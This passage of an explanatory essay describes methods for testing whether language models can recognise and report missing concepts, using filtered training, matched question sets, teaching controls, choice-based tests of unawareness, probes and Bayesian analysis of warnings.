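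A second model, trained on the same text with nothing removed, is a useful check. It should do much better on the continent questions. If it also reports more gaps on them than on the comparison questions, something other than the missing concept is causing the reports. Comparing the two models can also show how little a filter has removed. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports an experiment that filtered out the text supporting particular facts. The full model had learned only 52 facts that the filtered model had not in one body of text, and only 261 in another.

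Removing a concept after training is a poor substitute for never teaching it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared chess models that had never learned how to respond to check with models that had learned and then "unlearned" it. When training resumed without any examples of the skill, one group of unlearned models put 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes within 12 training steps, while the models that had never had the skill barely changed. The unlearned models had apparently kept most of what they needed to respond to check.

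### Making the questions comparable

Some questions are hard for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld the number zero from small language models. They removed numerals and mathematical symbols from the initial training text, and confirmed that the resulting model assigned arithmetic a much lower probability than a model trained on unfiltered text did. They then trained the models on single-digit arithmetic without zero, except as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models learned to solve these problems but never solved problems that involved zero.

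Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, withholding each of the other digits in turn. The models did better on digits in the middle of the range, and 0 and 9 were the hardest. So part of the difficulty with zero may come from its position at the end of the range, which testing zero alone could not have shown.

The wording needs similar care. To keep its task about concepts from becoming trivial, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) searches for stems such as "democra" and "jealous" and excludes examples that contain the concept's name or a close synonym. In the continents test, the researchers could search for "tecton" and "drift". Unfamiliar terms can also change the question the model answers. Jung and Gonen warn that a model may replace an invented term with a similar real one without saying so, and explain that instead.

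Finally, the researchers could check whether a word-counting classifier like Wagner's can tell the two sets apart. If it can, the model's reports may depend on vocabulary too.

### Why a restatement of confidence must fail

Suppose the model's reports depend only on its confidence, c. The share of continent questions on which it reports a gap is then:

P(report | continents) = Σ P(report | c) × P(c | continents)

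The first factor is the same for the comparison questions, because the model treats questions alike when it is equally confident about them. Matching the two sets makes the second factor the same too, so the totals must be equal, apart from chance. For example, suppose that in each set the model is 80% confident on half the questions and 40% confident on the rest. If it reports a gap on 10% of the questions at 80% confidence and 50% of those at 40%, it will report gaps on 30% of the questions in each set.

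Matching the sets on accuracy also rules out the possibility that a signal separates them only by detecting wrong answers. If the model gets 40 of the 100 questions right in each set, a signal that perfectly detected wrong answers would flag 60 in each and could not distinguish the sets.

Now suppose the model reports a gap on 30 of the 100 continent questions and 25 of the 100 comparison questions. The standard error of the difference is:

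√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.063

The standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 5. If the model reported gaps on 60 and 20 questions instead, the standard error would still be about 6 points, but the difference would be 40. A 5-point difference would reach two standard errors only with about 640 questions of each kind.

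This calculation treats the questions as independent, but all the continent questions depend on the same concept. A large difference might reflect something peculiar to that topic. A convincing test would therefore withhold many concepts and check whether the difference appears for most of them.

The researchers would also have to match more than one measure of confidence. Xia and colleagues asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognise a word, and the ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether the models could name it. Measures computed from the models, such as the probability a model gave to its own answer being correct, were better predictors. If the researchers matched only the stated ratings, a model's reports could still reflect one of these better measures.

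Xia and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to this test. They let models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. Among words the models had failed to produce 21 times, tip-of-the-tongue reports were about equally common whether or not the models could recognise the word (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50). The reports therefore did not reliably separate the two kinds of failure. But the first letter also helped with some of the words the models hadn't recognised, so this was not a clean comparison between having a word and lacking it.

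### Teaching the concept

The researchers can also teach the concept and see which answers change. They add a few paragraphs to the prompt explaining that continents move, without mentioning the reptile or directly answering any other test question. Then they ask all 200 questions again.

These tests need a control, because any added text can change a model's answers. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), three models received a table of expected scores along with science questions. In one version of the experiment, the table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. A suitable control for the continents test would be an equally long explanation of glassmaking.

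Asking a model again can also change its answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models would change their answers after being told they were wrong, and compared the results with those from a neutral message saying that the first answer had been lost in transmission.

The table gives invented counts of right answers for the case in which the model reported gaps on 60 and 20 questions.

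| Questions | No explanation | Continents explained | Glass explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on continents, gap reported | 12 | 45 | 13 |
| 40 on continents, no gap reported | 28 | 31 | 28 |
| 20 for comparison, gap reported | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 80 for comparison, no gap reported | 36 | 37 | 36 |

The explanation removes 33 of 48 errors (69%) on questions where the model had reported a gap about continents, and 3 of 12 (25%) on questions where it had not. This pattern would suggest that the reports identify the questions on which the missing concept matters. If the explanation removed the same share of errors in both groups, the reports would not distinguish those questions from the rest of the set.

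Better answers after an explanation don't prove that the model lacked the concept before, since the explanation might only have prompted it to use a concept it already had. Teaching an invented concept avoids this doubt, because no earlier text can contain it. The concept must differ from real ones, though, since a new name for a dog would teach only a synonym. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) therefore controls how its fictional concepts relate to other things.

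### Paying to keep options open

A model's statement that it lacks a concept may result from learning when such statements sound right. Economists often infer what people believe from their choices instead of their statements. In *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, Piermont (2017) imagines Hal, who wants a new phone in six months. His mother will buy it but wants instructions now.

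If Hal is only unsure about future prices, he can write a contingent plan, such as "Buy phone x if it costs less than phone y, and otherwise buy y." But if he suspects that there may be a better phone he has never heard of, he can't write a plan that includes it, so he might pay to postpone the choice.

Piermont proves that, with a finite number of possible situations, someone who is aware of every option can always write a plan at least as good as waiting. Such a person would pay nothing to delay. Someone who finds every possible plan unacceptable must know they may be unaware of something.

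In the drug example, a model with a variable for the gene could express the plan "If the test shows the variant, predict 'stays ill', and otherwise predict 'recovers'." A doctor who has never heard of gene variants could not, but might pay to wait for a specialist's opinion. A model without the gene variable would place no value on waiting, because it has no way to represent that it may be missing a concept. Measuring what an agent would pay to wait therefore detects awareness of unawareness, not unawareness itself, and a price of zero can mean either that nothing is missing or that the agent does not suspect that anything is.

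Asking Hal about a particular phone would make him aware of it. Piermont's procedure avoids this by having Hal write his own plan and name the lowest payment he would accept to commit to it. A random draw then sets an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, Hal receives the offered amount and must follow the plan. If it is lower, he keeps his options open. Hal does best by naming his true price. If keeping his options open is worth $30 to him, asking for $50 could make him miss an offer of $40, and asking for $20 could commit him to the plan for only $25.

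Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, proposes a different sign, which applies even to people who don't suspect they are missing anything. Someone is unaware of an event if their choices ignore both what would happen if it occurred and what would happen if it didn't. A doctor who had never heard of the variant would ignore both a prize for patients who carry it and a prize for patients who don't. But a researcher would have to mention the variant to describe these prizes, which could make the doctor aware of it.

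Choices could also show how strongly a person suspects that they lack a concept. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) use choices to derive how likely a person thinks they are to discover consequences they can't yet imagine.

### Do language models respond to prices?

Researchers could adapt Piermont's test by letting a language model choose between writing a plan for how it will answer a question after seeing further evidence and giving up points to postpone its answer. They would have to forbid plans such as "Give whatever answer the specialist gives", which cover unknown options without naming them. They would also need to assure the model that it can carry out its plan. Piermont notes that even people who are aware of every possibility may prefer to wait if they fear that a court won't enforce a contract.

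The larger difficulty is that many models don't treat lost points as something to avoid. In a study by You and colleagues, models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, and consulting deducted up to 1.5 points. At the maximum deduction, consulting the expert scored at most −0.5 points, while answering alone never scored below zero. All seven main models still consulted the expert, on between 21% and 94% of questions. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly did so more than half the time.

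The models also responded only weakly to the expert's accuracy. If they were maximising their scores, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no charge, should have increased consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from −4 to +6 points. In some cases, wording had a larger effect. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, at no charge, increased consultations by up to 23 points.

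A model's willingness to pay therefore can't show awareness of unawareness as Piermont's theorem describes. Comparing matched sets of questions could still be informative. If a model paid to wait on 60 of the continent questions but only 20 of the others, a general tendency to ask for help would not explain the difference.

There is some evidence that models' choices reflect what they know. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, and controlled for clues such as a question's topic and length. Many models were more likely to answer questions they had got right before, and newer models generally did better. But the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.3 at most. The result also concerns confidence in an answer, which the matched comparison is meant to exclude.

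### Concepts that a model can partly build

The model in the invented example presumably knows what continents are and what it means to move. It might combine the two ideas, and then it would be misleading to say that it simply lacked the concept. Researchers should therefore measure how far a model is from having a concept, and not only whether it has one.

Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check in a new game, these models gave the move actually played the top rank among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, almost as often as fully trained models (68 to 71%). They were worse at telling which replies were legal. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped legality, they ranked the legal move higher in both positions for 65 to 78% of the pairs, compared with 93 to 97% for fully trained models. The models trained without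 checks had therefore still learned much of how to respond to one.

One measure of how far a model is from a missing skill is the training it needs to acquire that skill, as a share of what a new model would need. For chess models trained on everything except the moves played in check, that share was less than 1% at the most advanced stage of training, or 3 to 7.5% including some preparatory steps.

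To check that the partly trained models weren't just fast learners in general, Marosi and Antal made up a rule by systematically swapping the labels of the moves. New models learned the real and made-up rules at almost the same speed, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the made-up one, so their head start was specific to the real skill. A language model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern when its training had omitted the names of capital cities. It needed 12 times as much data to learn shuffled capitals as real ones, compared with 1.3 times for a new model.

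Test scores were a poor guide to this distance. Among models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the scores correctly predicted which of two models would learn it more easily only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Two models can therefore score equally badly even though one is much closer to the concept.

The number of examples a model needs to learn a concept also depends on what else it has learned. Zeng and colleagues' language model solved more than 60% of problems involving zero when 64 of its 10,000 training problems included zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. A model of the same size without language training needed about twice as many examples to do as well. In the continents test, researchers could measure how many examples the model needs to learn each withheld concept and see whether it reports gaps more often for concepts that need more.

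### Concepts that a probe can miss

Looking inside the network can show that a model has information it isn't using, though it may not establish that a concept is absent. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, uses a probe to investigate why a model fails to report a fault, comparing the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers on the same cases. If the probe detects a fault that the model's answers miss, the network contains information about that fault.

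A failed probe is harder to interpret. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one. The network computes both, but a standard analysis of its internal activity shows the easy feature clearly and the hard one barely. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains how linear probes can work on familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones.

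*Representation in large language models* (2025) defends the more favourable view that if every probe researchers try fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The evidence would be stronger if the same kind of probe found the concept in the twin trained on unfiltered text. That would show that the method can detect the concept, though the filtered model might still represent it in another form.

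### Warnings that are always true

If a model added "I may be missing something" to every answer, the caveat would always be true, but the model would report a gap on all 100 questions in each set.

Under Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds that a question depends on a missing concept by the ratio of the two reporting rates. With 60 and 20 reports, the ratio is 3, so a probability of 50% rises to 75%. With 30 and 25 reports, the probability rises only to 55%, and with 100 and 100 it stays at 50%.

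Missing concepts may be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If only 1 question in 100 depends on a missing concept, a warning with a ratio of 3 raises the probability that a concept is missing from 1% to about 3%, so about 97% of warnings would be false alarms. A useful warning would have to be more selective. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) models people who expect different kinds of surprise in different situations and choose accordingly. If an AI model likewise reported gaps on 60% of the questions with a missing concept but only 2% of the others, a report would raise the probability from 1% to 23%.
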